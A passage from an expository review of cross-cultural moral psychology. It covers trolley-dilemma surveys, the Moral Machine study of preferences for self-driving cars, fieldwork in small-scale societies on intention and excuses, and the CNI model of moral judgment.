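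When the researchers included people who already knew such dilemmas, the evidence for the interaction became overwhelming in the Southern cluster. When they excluded nobody, it became strong in the Eastern cluster too. The evidence from the speedboat stories remained inconclusive in both clusters either way. Those stories may have been harder to follow outside the West, since they were written for Americans. 19% of Eastern participants reported being confused by the material, compared with 9% of Western ones.

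Bago and colleagues had expected force and intention to matter more in collectivist countries, where people are said to feel guilt and shame more intensely. The planned tests were inconclusive, and the researchers found no evidence that people in collectivist countries accept less sacrifice overall. If culture affects how much sacrifice people accept, the contrast between individualist and collectivist societies doesn't seem to capture that effect well. This fits the finding that relational mobility predicted acceptance even after controlling for individualism.

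About 65% of those who finished this survey were women, whereas most visitors to the trolley website were men, so gender imbalance is unlikely to explain why people in both samples disliked the use of force. But both samples were young and well educated. Researchers also can't tell from a single rating whether force strengthens people's commitment to the rule or weakens their concern for the five. They need more elaborate models to separate the two.

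### When lives are unequal

The boxcar cases give almost no information about the victims, but *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) focused on who they were. Visitors to the same website chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and in whether they were crossing legally. This tested whether people think the rule against killing protects everyone equally when someone has to die.

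The team collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Because the website varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one improved a group's chance of survival, averaged over all the others. The chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. If one of the two groups must die, their chances add up to 1, so

$$p - (1-p) = 0.49, \qquad p = 0.745.$$

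Participants thus spared the young in roughly three out of four such choices. The other two strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Participants only weakly preferred letting the car stay on course, so the difference between killing and letting die, which is crucial to an act-based rule, had little effect on their choices. People may apply different rules to a car than to a man beside a railway.

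Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their answers into three clusters, which Bago's team later used. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker than average in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people.

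Participants from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they were used to seeing people break such rules without punishment. Participants from more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between rich and poor, and those from individualist countries gave more weight to the number of lives. Within the sample, however, dividing participants by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

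Forced choices may make people seem to want to rank lives when they would rather not. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% wanted self-driving cars to save women over men. Among those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did, and about 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. A forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a firm conviction, so many people with a slight preference can appear to hold a strict rule.

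Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the equality option sounded more attractive because, unlike the other two, it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had used wording less favourable to equality in a second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. The Moral Machine team also had data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each preference and could choose the middle for equal treatment. Most visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. The slider answers clearly contradicted visitors' choices only on status, where visitors had chosen to favour high-status people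 but asked for equality on the slider.

The sliders started at positions based on each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the results were similar when the team counted only visitors who had moved the slider in question. Many people would probably defend the preferences for saving more lives and younger lives, but the preference for saving high-status lives looks more like a bias they would disown.

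### What people would do and what they think others accept

Jiang and Harvey compared how 94 English and 94 Chinese participants responded to Switch and Footbridge in their first languages. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, and then said how likely they were to carry it out themselves.

Both groups were less likely to act than their estimates of other people's approval would suggest. Earlier studies usually found that people are more willing to sacrifice someone than to call it acceptable, but those studies asked participants whether they personally found it acceptable. Jiang and Harvey suggest that people like to see themselves as more principled than others, because people who refuse to sacrifice anyone seem more trustworthy.

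The English and Chinese participants gave similar estimates of how many people would approve, but the Chinese participants were less willing to act. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove. The evidence for this is thin. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Willingness fell short of expected approval by different amounts in the two groups, but this difference was barely significant (p = .042). The follow-up tests on each question seem to have treated each participant's four answers as independent, which overstates the tests' precision. The English participants were on average 13 years older, and the study did not measure how much weight participants gave to disapproval.

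The experiment also varied whether the train would kill people or injure them severely without lasting consequences. Participants gave much the same answers in both cases. Theorists of moral grammar had predicted this, because they think people apply similar prohibitions to battery and homicide. However, someone who weighs harms and benefits might also answer the same way in both cases, since the choice is still between harming one person and harming five.

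### Everyday dilemmas in Tehran

Few people will ever have to stop a boxcar, so the agreement between countries might be limited to unusual cases. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) used 150 short stories about ordinary life that American researchers had developed. In one, someone lends money to a struggling musician. A panel of psychiatrists found only four of the stories implausible in Iran. Twenty-five hospital employees in Tehran then rated each story on 13 scales, such as harm, illegality, premeditation and moral appropriateness.

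The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, and found the same three groups as in the American data: the violation of norms, intention, and emotional response. The main exception was how social an act seemed, which grouped strongly with emotion in the American data but not clearly with any group in the Tehran data.

Iranians and Americans could show this similarity and still reach very different verdicts. If Iranians rated every act two points less appropriate than Americans did, the ratings would still rise and fall together, and the factor analysis would give the same result. The study therefore suggests that people in both countries notice similar features of a case, but not that they condemn the same acts. Even the first conclusion is tentative, because there were only 25 participants, all university-educated.

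### A shared ranking and different thresholds

The trolley results invite a simple explanation, that people everywhere find the same sacrifices worse than others but draw the line in different places. Let $p$ be the share of a country's people who accept a sacrifice, $R$ how ready they are to sacrifice someone, and $D$ how objectionable the case seems. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{R}{D}.$$

If countries differed only in $R$, the odds of acceptance would rise or fall by the same factor in every case. The bottom two rows of the table below show how the average figures would then change.

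| Readiness to sacrifice | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 42 countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| One third of the average | 59% | 46% | 26% |
| Three times the average | 93% | 89% | 76% |

The dilemmas rank in the same order of acceptance however strict or permissive a country is. But overall readiness to accept a sacrifice doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. Jiang and Harvey cite a survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) in which 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese respondents accepted the sacrifice in Switch, compared with 39% and 22% in Footbridge. The odds of acceptance were 3.9 times as high among Americans as among Chinese respondents in Switch, but only 2.3 times as high in Footbridge. A difference in readiness alone would have produced the same ratio in both.

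The 42-country survey supports the same conclusion. Among countries with large enough samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar. The gap between Loop and Footbridge, however, varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones, which is the opposite of what random error would produce. People in different countries therefore seem to agree on which sacrifice is worse, but not on how bad a sacrifice must be to become unacceptable, and perhaps not on how much worse it is to push someone.

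### Social risk, different rules or different extension

None of these surveys asked participants what rule they were applying, and people who accept "do not kill" may also hold other rules that apply to the boxcar. In an earlier study that Jiang and Harvey describe, the most common reason Chinese participants gave for not diverting the train was that they had no right to intervene. That sounds like a rule about who may decide other people's fates. Someone who holds it could understand "do not kill" the same way a typical American does and still not divert the train.

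Chinese and Japanese participants might also privately approve of the sacrifice but hesitate to say so. Acting exposes a person to more praise and more blame than doing nothing, and *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* explains that avoiding a bad reputation matters more where people can't easily replace their friends. But participants visited the website anonymously, so they had little reputation to protect, and they were judging what a man in blue should do. Fear of disapproval at that moment therefore can't explain much. Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure could also make some ideas unthinkable. People under such pressure would sincerely extend the rule more strictly, so social risk would be a cause of their extension pattern rather than a rival explanation for their answers.

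To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask the same people what they privately think is right, what they would do, and what others would think of them. They would also have to vary whether anyone else sees the answers. The differences between countries should shrink when answers are private if people were hiding their views, but remain if they had absorbed the stricter view.

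Comparisons between cases are better evidence of how people extend moral rules than differences in overall acceptance are. A person who believes she has no right to intervene, or who worries about her reputation, has much the same reason to hold back in Switch and in Loop. If she accepts one and rejects the other, she is probably responding to whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. Footbridge is harder to interpret because pushing someone may look worse to others than flipping a switch. But if that were the main reason countries differ, the gap between American and Chinese respondents should have been larger in Footbridge, and Ahlenius and Tännsjö found it larger in Switch.

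The shared order is therefore the best evidence in these surveys that people in different countries extend the rule in similar ways, while the differences in acceptance could have several causes. Both findings come mainly from young, educated people with internet access, which is one reason researchers have also presented trolley cases to communities in Papua and Nicaragua.

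## Field studies in small-scale societies

Internet surveys miss anyone who cannot get online or read one of the survey's languages. Anthropologists who visit a village can interview these people, and they don't have to rely on volunteers who enjoy moral puzzles. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) first interviewed about three quarters of the adults in a Nicaraguan village and later every available adult. An interviewer can also check that a participant has understood the story and write down what the participant says while deciding.

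The main drawback of these studies is their small samples. If 30 villagers split evenly over an act, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with 7 points for 200 people, the smallest national sample in the 42-country trolley survey. Translation and unfamiliar stories also cause problems. Winking and Koster had two people translate their second set of stories into Mayangna, the local language, and a third translate them back into Spanish to expose discrepancies. Villagers still had many questions about long stories with foreign objects. The research assistant had to answer without hinting at what was right, for example by saying that five people "would not die" rather than that they would be "saved". These conversations helped people understand the stories but made each interview slightly different.

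### Accidents in ten societies

Most people in industrialised countries excuse someone who takes another person's bag by mistake. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people elsewhere do the same. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies that live by foraging, herding or growing their own food: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two groups were from Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

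Each participant heard four short stories, in which someone took another person's bag, hit a person, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. Some versions said the act was deliberate, and others said it was an accident. The rest didn't mention intention but gave the character a motive for or against the act, such as seeing that the bag held expensive things or nothing of value. Motives affected the ratings about as much as stated intentions did, so the researchers combined the two into high and low intent. On five-point scales, participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of them. Participants also said whether they thought the act was deliberate and how it affected the victim, which helps separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about the moral judgment.

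Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 5. If half of the participants would call an accident "very bad", for example, about 83% would say the same of the deliberate act. The researchers' model also estimates how much this effect varied between societies. On a logarithmic scale, the effect averaged 1.62 with a standard deviation of 0.51, so about two thirds of societies should fall between

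$$e^{1.62-0.51} \approx 3.0 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{1.62+0.51} \approx 8.4.$$

In the same example, 75% of people in a society at the low end would call the deliberate act very bad, compared with 89% in a society at the high end.

Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no statistically significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. Participants overall considered theft and poisoning the most harmful of the four acts, yet for these acts intention mattered a great deal in the two Western samples and little or not at all among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. Each society had about 32 participants, so only about 16 would have heard the high-intent version of a given story and about 16 the low-intent version. A null result for one story in one society is therefore weak evidence, and the variation across all ten societies is more convincing.

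Societies differed most over theft and hardly at all over the food taboo, where intention had little effect anywhere. People in different places therefore disagreed most about accidentally breaking a rule that nearly all of them would recognise. The researchers had expected the most disagreement over the food taboo, because earlier Western studies had found that intention matters less for such rules than for rules about harm.

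### Which excuses people accept

Barrett and colleagues also told stories in which someone deliberately hits another person but has a possible excuse.

| Excuse | What happens in the story | How people judged it, compared with hitting someone without an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | The other person is attacking him | Much milder nearly everywhere, and praiseworthy in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa |
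| Necessity | He has to get to a bucket to put out a fire | Much milder nearly everywhere, and praiseworthy in Storozhnitsa |
| Mistake of fact | He thinks he is breaking up a fight, but the two people are playing | Much milder in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but no milder on Yasawa |
| Insanity | He has a history of mental illness | Much milder in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but no milder on Yasawa |
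| Different moral beliefs | He thinks it is good to toughen up a weak person by hitting him | No milder anywhere |

Societies mostly agreed on how to treat the excuses. In the researchers' model, the variance between excuses was 3.13, more than four times the variance in how particular societies treated particular excuses (0.73). As with the trolley cases, people mostly ranked the acts in the same order but differed in how much allowance they made for excuses.

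People nearly everywhere accepted the two excuses that depend on things bystanders can see, such as an attacker or a fire, but they were divided over the two that depend on someone's state of mind. Barrett and colleagues note that some Pacific societies have norms against speculating about other people's reasons, which might explain the Yasawan answers. The model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* suggests another possible explanation, since a claim such as "I thought they were really fighting" is easier to fake than a fire.

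Barrett and colleagues offer several explanations, though they did not design the study to test them. In large societies, outsiders often have to settle disputes using explicit standards of evidence, which may have encouraged more elaborate norms about intention. Some communities hold a whole family responsible for what one member does, so the member's state of mind may matter less. Some differences might also be accidents of history.

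### Whether the ratings are comparable

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, that the ratings might not mean the same thing in different places. He doubted that ideas such as "bad person" or "on purpose" are similar enough across cultures to compare numerically. The Yasawans had judged all four acts equally mildly, whether or not they were deliberate, and Sperber suspected that they thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another.

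Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories might explain some, much or even all of the variation. The team had to choose between comparing many societies and understanding a few in depth, and it chose to compare many. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how the paper could then conclude that moral judgments themselves vary.

The Yasawans judged self-defence and necessity more leniently than an unprovoked blow, so they were evidently willing to use the scale to distinguish between acts. This counts against Sperber's suspicion, but it doesn't show that they understood the theft story in the same way as people in Los Angeles.

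A single rating of how bad an act is could mix two judgments, one about blame and one about what the act would do to society. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) found that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people suffer, and the whole community has to repair the damage. People there take intention into account for other wrongs, and Astuti and Bloch argue that they understand its role in incest too. They consider blame separately from the effect incest would have on society.

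Barrett and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that people extend the standard excuses differently, because the researchers used the same stories everywhere and asked about the facts separately. But they did not ask participants to state the rule. If a community's rule is that anyone who takes a bag must make up for the loss, it would not matter whether the person took it by mistake. That community would have a different rule about theft, rather than extending the same rule differently.

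### Opposite answers in Papua and Nicaragua

Two trolley studies show how much small-scale societies can differ. In *Trolley Dilemma in Papua* (2020), Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues reported that the Yali, who grow their own food in the highlands of Indonesian Papua, were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save five. According to Winking and Koster, the Yali accepted the sacrifice less often than any group in earlier research. Winking and Koster themselves found some of the highest acceptance rates on record in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people, who also grow most of their own food.

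The researchers first asked 95 villagers what they would do. Some heard the usual trolley stories, and others heard versions about stampeding cattle. In the cattle versions, a man could save five people by closing a gate, which would send the cattle towards one other man, or by pushing a man off a fence into their path.

| Story | Villagers who would act | Average acceptance in 42 countries |
|---|---|---|
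| Trolley, pull a switch | 93.5% | 81% |
| Trolley, push a man | 78.1% | 51% |
| Stampede, close a gate | 93.9% | – |
| Stampede, push a man | 62.1% | – |

These figures may be too high. Forty-seven people answered in two rounds of interviews, usually at least a week apart, and the number who refused to act rose from four (8.5%) to 13 (27.7%). About 72% would have acted the second time, not far above 66%, the midpoint between the 42-country averages for the switch and the push. The researchers could only guess why the answers changed.

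The second study is stronger evidence. All 120 available adults rated a man's decision to sacrifice one person to save others on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". In every story, at least 60% called it good or very good, and at most 22% called it bad or very bad. They rated pushing the man almost as highly as pulling the switch, with averages of 3.64 and 3.70 out of 5. The gap was larger in the stampede stories, at 3.44 and 3.68, but neither difference was statistically significant. Using one man's body to save others may therefore bother these villagers less than it bothers most people in the internet surveys.

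Most villagers volunteered reasons, and 73% of their comments appealed to the number of lives saved. Some raised concerns that rarely come up in discussions of trolley problems. One person pointed out how much work it would be to bury five people, another that the Mayangna are few, and a third that many children would be left without support. Hardly anyone mentioned a right to life or said that killing is wrong in itself.

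The Yali also considered the consequences, but different ones. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, explained in PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021) that the Yali feared the dead man's relatives would take revenge on the killer, his family or even his whole village. If the killing led to $r$ further deaths, $1+r$ people would die, compared with five if he did nothing. Refusing would save lives whenever $r$ was greater than 4, and fewer revenge deaths would be enough to make someone refuse if he cared most about his own family. Some of the Yali may therefore have refused for the same reason that the Nicaraguans accepted.

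Revenge killings occur in the Nicaraguan area too, though probably less often. Only one villager, an elderly person, mentioned them, and still thought the man was right because he saved five people. Winking and Koster tentatively suggest that acceptance is high because people who often face illness, injury and violence, with little to fall back on, may have to get used to weighing lives. But the Yali are also a small farming community, so a society's size and how it gets its food are not enough to predict how its members judge a sacrifice.

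### Calling a man to his death or failing to warn him

In *Mayan morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) tested whether people in a rural Maya community in Mexico treat the rule against killing as act-based. In one story, a truck is speeding towards five pedestrians, who will be saved if another man steps into its path. In one version, a bystander calls the man into the road. In the other, the man is already about to walk into the road and the bystander says nothing. People in earlier studies generally judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. The Maya participants judged the two about equally, although they objected more to harm that involved physical contact or used someone as a means.

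According to The Psychologist, Abarbanell and Hauser suggested that the reason was the community's "highly intertwined social relations and their associated obligations". When villagers all depend on one another, keeping silent may betray a neighbour as badly as calling him into the road. A 1996 study by Haidt and Baron supports this idea: participants judged omissions more leniently than actions between strangers, but not between friends.

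Winking and Koster repeated the truck story in Nicaragua, along with a stampede version, and also found no preference for omissions. In the truck story, the average rating was 3.51 for the man who stayed silent and 3.58 for the man who called out. With about 60 people hearing each version, the 95% confidence interval excludes a preference for omissions of half a standard deviation, the typical size in earlier studies, but does not exclude a preference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

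However, the Maya participants thought that calling out and staying silent were equally bad, whereas the Nicaraguans thought they were equally good. Close social ties could explain why both groups treated an omission like an act, but not why only the Nicaraguans approved of both.

These results are relevant to Ayars and Nichols's theory that people learn to expect act-based rules. Under this theory, if Maya children grow up with many rules that also forbid letting harm happen, they should more readily interpret a new rule that way. The Maya study did not measure what other rules people had learned, so it cannot confirm this.

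### Wrongs long ago and far away

Experiments with invented rules found that people sometimes apply a rule only to certain groups. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues tested whether distance also limits how people apply serious moral rules. They interviewed 237 adults in California, Storozhnitsa and five of the small-scale societies in Barrett's study. Participants judged seven wrongs, including theft, rape, wife-beating and bribing a witness. They then judged each act again, supposing that an important local person had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

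According to one influential theory in psychology, people regard moral rules as binding everywhere, whatever authorities think. Fessler and colleagues expected condemnation to weaken with distance, because people gain little by condemning someone they will never deal with. In all seven societies they studied, participants on average judged acts less harshly if they were distant in time or place. An authority's approval also softened judgments in four of the societies. The Ukrainian villagers were the most influenced by these factors and the Yasawans the least, with Californians in between.

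Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, objected that only a minority of participants had softened their judgments, and that even fewer had decided that a distant wrong was acceptable. They also thought the researchers should have asked only whether an act was wrong, not how wrong. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that their theory predicts weaker condemnation, not approval. When they reduced the answers to two categories, the effect remained in six of the seven societies. They added that people who softened their judgments outnumbered those who hardened them by more than 4 to 1 for an authority's approval, 9 to 1 for distance in time and 11 to 1 for distance in place.

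Those ratios overstate the effect. The main analysis included only people who had first called an act "bad" or "extremely bad", and anyone who had chosen "extremely bad" could only become more lenient. Suppose answers drift at random by one step, equally often in either direction where there is room. If a share $e$ of people begin at "extremely bad", the ratio of softer to harsher answers will be

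$$\frac{1}{1-e}.$$

With three quarters starting there, chance alone would produce a ratio of 4 to 1. A ratio of 11 to 1 would require 91% to start there, so chance is a less likely explanation for the effect of distance. But the questions always came in the same order, authority first and place last, and the ratios rise in that order. Some people may have become more lenient because they were judging the same act for the third or fourth time.

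Participants may also have been reporting what people in the distant place would think. Fessler and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they note that the effect of distance varied between wrongs. Later experiments in *Folk Moral Objectivism* found that most people consider an unjust harm wrong wherever it happens. The two findings are compatible if people think a rule still applies far away but care less when someone breaks it. The seven-society study is therefore better evidence of how strongly people condemn a wrong than of where they think a rule applies.

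Some observations are more directly about whom a rule protects. Sperber quotes research reporting that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. In Nicaragua, four villagers told Winking and Koster in a group discussion that one should always save the most lives, but then agreed that they would not close the gate if the one person on the other side was a woman.

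### Choices the fieldwork did not test

Of the five choices people make when they extend a rule, these societies differ most clearly in which acts the rule covers and when an exception is justified. They differed over accidents, mistakes, insanity and sacrificing one person for five, and the Maya and Nicaraguan participants did not make the usual distinction between acts and omissions. There is less evidence about whom a rule protects, and it consists mostly of a few remarks and the finding that people condemned distant acts less strongly.

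None of these studies examined what people assume about unlisted cases, or whether they follow a rule's wording or its purpose when the two conflict. To test the second question in a community with few written rules, a researcher would first have to establish that people share a fixed wording. Spoken rules with an obvious purpose, such as the Nicaraguan villagers' rule that anyone who misses communal work must pay a fine, might be a good place to start.

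Comparing villages also gives little information about the people within them. When participants judged Barrett and colleagues' stories about excuses, the variance in overall harshness was 1.6 between individuals and only 0.37 between societies. A person's judgments of other cases therefore predicted how severely she judged much better than where she lived did.

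## Measures of how far individuals rely on rules or consequences

Psychologists have several measures of how individuals differ in their moral judgments. Most present cases where a moral norm conflicts with the option that has the best expected results, and record how often each person follows the norm.

Much of this research grew out of dual-process theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene proposed to explain answers to the trolley cases. According to the theory, the thought of harming someone sets off a quick emotional reaction against doing it, while slower, deliberate reasoning weighs harms and benefits. Pushing a man off a footbridge arouses strong emotion, so many people refuse, whereas flipping a switch arouses less, so the reasoning more often prevails. Greene linked the emotional reaction to deontological judgments, which follow a moral norm even when breaking it would do more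 good, and the reasoning to utilitarian judgments, which favour the best overall result.

### What a single dilemma leaves open

Researchers often score people by one or two trolley cases, counting action as utilitarian and inaction as deontological. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with 183 people in China in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*. Of the adolescents, 77% would pull the lever, compared with 45% of the young adults. Participants then discussed the cases in groups of three. Among the groups that decided not to act, some said that nobody has the right to decide whether another person lives or dies, while others worried about legal trouble or blamed the five people for standing on the track. All these groups counted as deontological, although worrying about legal trouble is different from respecting a moral rule.

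*To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, points out that a person may also refuse because she would rather not get involved at all. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a version of the footbridge case that separates this reluctance from respect for the norm. A man is about to fall off the bridge, and his body would stop the trolley and save the five, but a bystander could grab his arm. Someone who wants to protect the man's life will refuse to push him in the original case and grab his arm in this one, while someone who dislikes getting involved will do nothing in either case.

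Accepting the sacrifice is just as ambiguous. People with psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of remorse, accept it more often than others. They may be less bothered by killing someone, and are unlikely to care more about the general good.

### Four versions of the same dilemma

Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model (short for consequences, norms and inaction) in 2017. It separates these influences by using four versions of each dilemma. One dilemma is loosely based on the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014 and whose return home for treatment was controversial. Participants imagine that they run a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus.

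In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but would kill the student, who has an immune deficiency, so a norm against killing forbids giving it to her. In the other two, the virus will kill the student unless she leaves quarantine for treatment at home, which could spread the infection, so a norm of saving life requires letting her go. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which changes whether acting does more good than harm.

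The model describes each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability $C$, a person chooses the option with the better results. If she doesn't, then with probability $N$ she does what the norm requires. If neither consequences nor the norm settles her answer, she stays inactive with probability $I$ and acts with probability $1-I$. When a norm forbids the act and its benefits exceed its costs, the probability that she acts is therefore

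$$C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

When a norm requires the act and its benefits exceed its costs, the norm adds another route to acting:

$$C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

If the costs exceed the benefits, the $C$ at the start of each formula drops out, because consequences now favour inaction.

Suppose Anna has scores of $C = 0.2$, $N = 0.6$ and $I = 0.5$, and Ben has $C = 0.2$, $N = 0.2$ and $I = 0.75$. Ben pays less attention to norms than Anna and is more reluctant to act.

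| What the person could do | Norm | Benefits exceed costs? | Anna acts | Ben acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine to stop a deadly virus | forbids it | yes | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Give the fatal medicine to stop stomach cramps | forbids it | no | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Release the student and risk spreading stomach cramps | requires it | yes | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Release the student and risk spreading a deadly virus | requires it | no | 0.64 | 0.32 |

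Anna and Ben agree on the medicine cases, which resemble the trolley cases, but Anna is much more likely to release the student. A researcher who used only the medicine cases would wrongly conclude that they think alike. Agreement on one case therefore doesn't predict agreement on the next, even when both cases involve the same person's life.

Researchers calculate the scores from the answers. The gap between Anna's first two probabilities, $0.36 - 0.16$, gives her $C$ of 0.2. The gap between the two cases where benefits exceed costs, $0.84 - 0.36 = 0.48$, equals $(1-C)N$, so her $N$ is 0.6. Her $I$ follows from any of the four formulas. Because the model uses only three scores to account for four probabilities, it can be wrong. It implies that the gap between the two medicine cases equals the gap between the two release cases, and with a few exceptions the model has fitted the data adequately.

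Scoring a single person reliably takes many dilemmas. The original set has 24, six of each version. If Anna's true chance of acting is 0.36, the share of six dilemmas in which she acts has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Doubling the set to 48, as researchers later did, reduces the error to about 14 points. *CAN Algorithm* notes that the model's creators considered scores for individuals unreliable with only 24 dilemmas.

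### Who differs, and by how much

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. For traits measured in several studies, they averaged each trait's correlation with each score across those studies.

| Trait | Consequences ($C$) | Norms ($N$) | Inaction ($I$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | no reliable link | .50 | .27 |
| Psychopathic traits | −.15 | −.45 | −.16 |
| More reflective thinking | .08 | .12 | no reliable link |
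| Religiosity | no reliable link | no reliable link | no reliable link |

People with psychopathic traits accept sacrifices because norms do little to restrain them. They are much less responsive to norms than other people, and slightly less responsive to the general good.

Gender has the largest average correlation in the table, but it comes from only four samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from .12 to .76. Gender could therefore account for anywhere from 1% to 57% of the variation in sensitivity to norms.

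Scores on these measures are more strongly related to personality than to politics. In the studies that found reliable links with broad personality traits, the correlations ranged from .18 to .46. The best-supported link is that agreeable people are more sensitive to norms, and it was the only one to reappear among American undergraduates. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, but the correlations were .12 to .13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably in their sensitivity to norms, though each group expected its own side to respect norms more.

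The results for reflective thinking are a problem for dual-process theory, which implies that reflection strengthens cost-benefit reasoning and leaves deontological judgment unchanged. In these studies, reflective thinking correlated with both, and slightly more strongly with sensitivity to norms. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports a similar result from experiments that asked people to think about their reasons before answering. Following a norm may take some thought, which would also fit Flanagan and colleagues' finding that time pressure weakened the influence of a rule's wording. But both correlations are so small that thinking style predicts very little about an individual.

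The scores also predict some behaviour outside the dilemmas. Participants guessed the results of 70 coin tosses and could earn more by lying about how many they got right. Those with higher $N$ scores were less likely to cheat, whether the money went to them or to charity. Higher $C$ scores did not predict more cheating for charity, although they might have if they reflected a general willingness to break rules for a good cause.

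### Japanese and American answers

Japanese participants were among the least willing to sacrifice anyone in the 42-country trolley survey. The CNI studies do not support the explanation that they hold more strictly to the rule against killing. Speckmann and colleagues compared 392 Americans and Japanese and found that the Japanese had a stronger preference for inaction and were less sensitive to consequences, while sensitivity to norms did not differ reliably. In a second comparison, which also included Chinese students, the Japanese again preferred inaction more than the Americans did, but the Americans were more sensitive to norms, and sensitivity to consequences did not differ reliably. Gawronski and Ng consider only the Japanese preference for inaction well supported.

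Speckmann and colleagues had expected these differences to depend on whether people see themselves as independent or as bound up with others, but neither view of the self predicted the preference for inaction. The American participants scored higher than the Japanese on both views.

The Chinese results are harder to reconcile with the trolley surveys. Chinese students were no more reluctant to act than Americans, were less sensitive to norms and did not differ reliably in sensitivity to consequences. People with such scores should accept sacrifices more often than Americans, but Chinese participants in the surveys accepted them less often. Differences in age, education or the date of the study may explain the conflict, because the researchers compared Chinese students and Japanese online workers with American online workers from an earlier study.

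A preference for inaction can also come from a rule. A person who lives by "first, do no harm", or who thinks she has no right to decide other people's fates, will tend to leave things as they are in all four versions. The model would classify her as reluctant to act, not as sensitive to norms. The Japanese results therefore rule out a stronger response to the norms in these dilemmas as an explanation, but they do not show that rules play no part.

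### Objections to the CNI model

Some critics found that participants did not see the dilemmas as the researchers had classified them. For example, a participant may disagree about which option has the better results or whether a norm applies. In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied that the critics had misunderstood the model, because its scores describe patterns of answers and do not depend on what people are thinking. On this view, Anna's $N$ of 0.6 means that her answers conform to a norm, even if she never considers one. A later check of the individual dilemmas supported all but one, about a journalist abducted by terrorists.

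This reply protects the model but makes it less useful for studying how people extend rules. Ben might give the student the fatal medicine because he thinks the rule against killing has an exception for epidemics, or because he thinks the rule applies but he should break it. His $N$ score would be the same in both cases.

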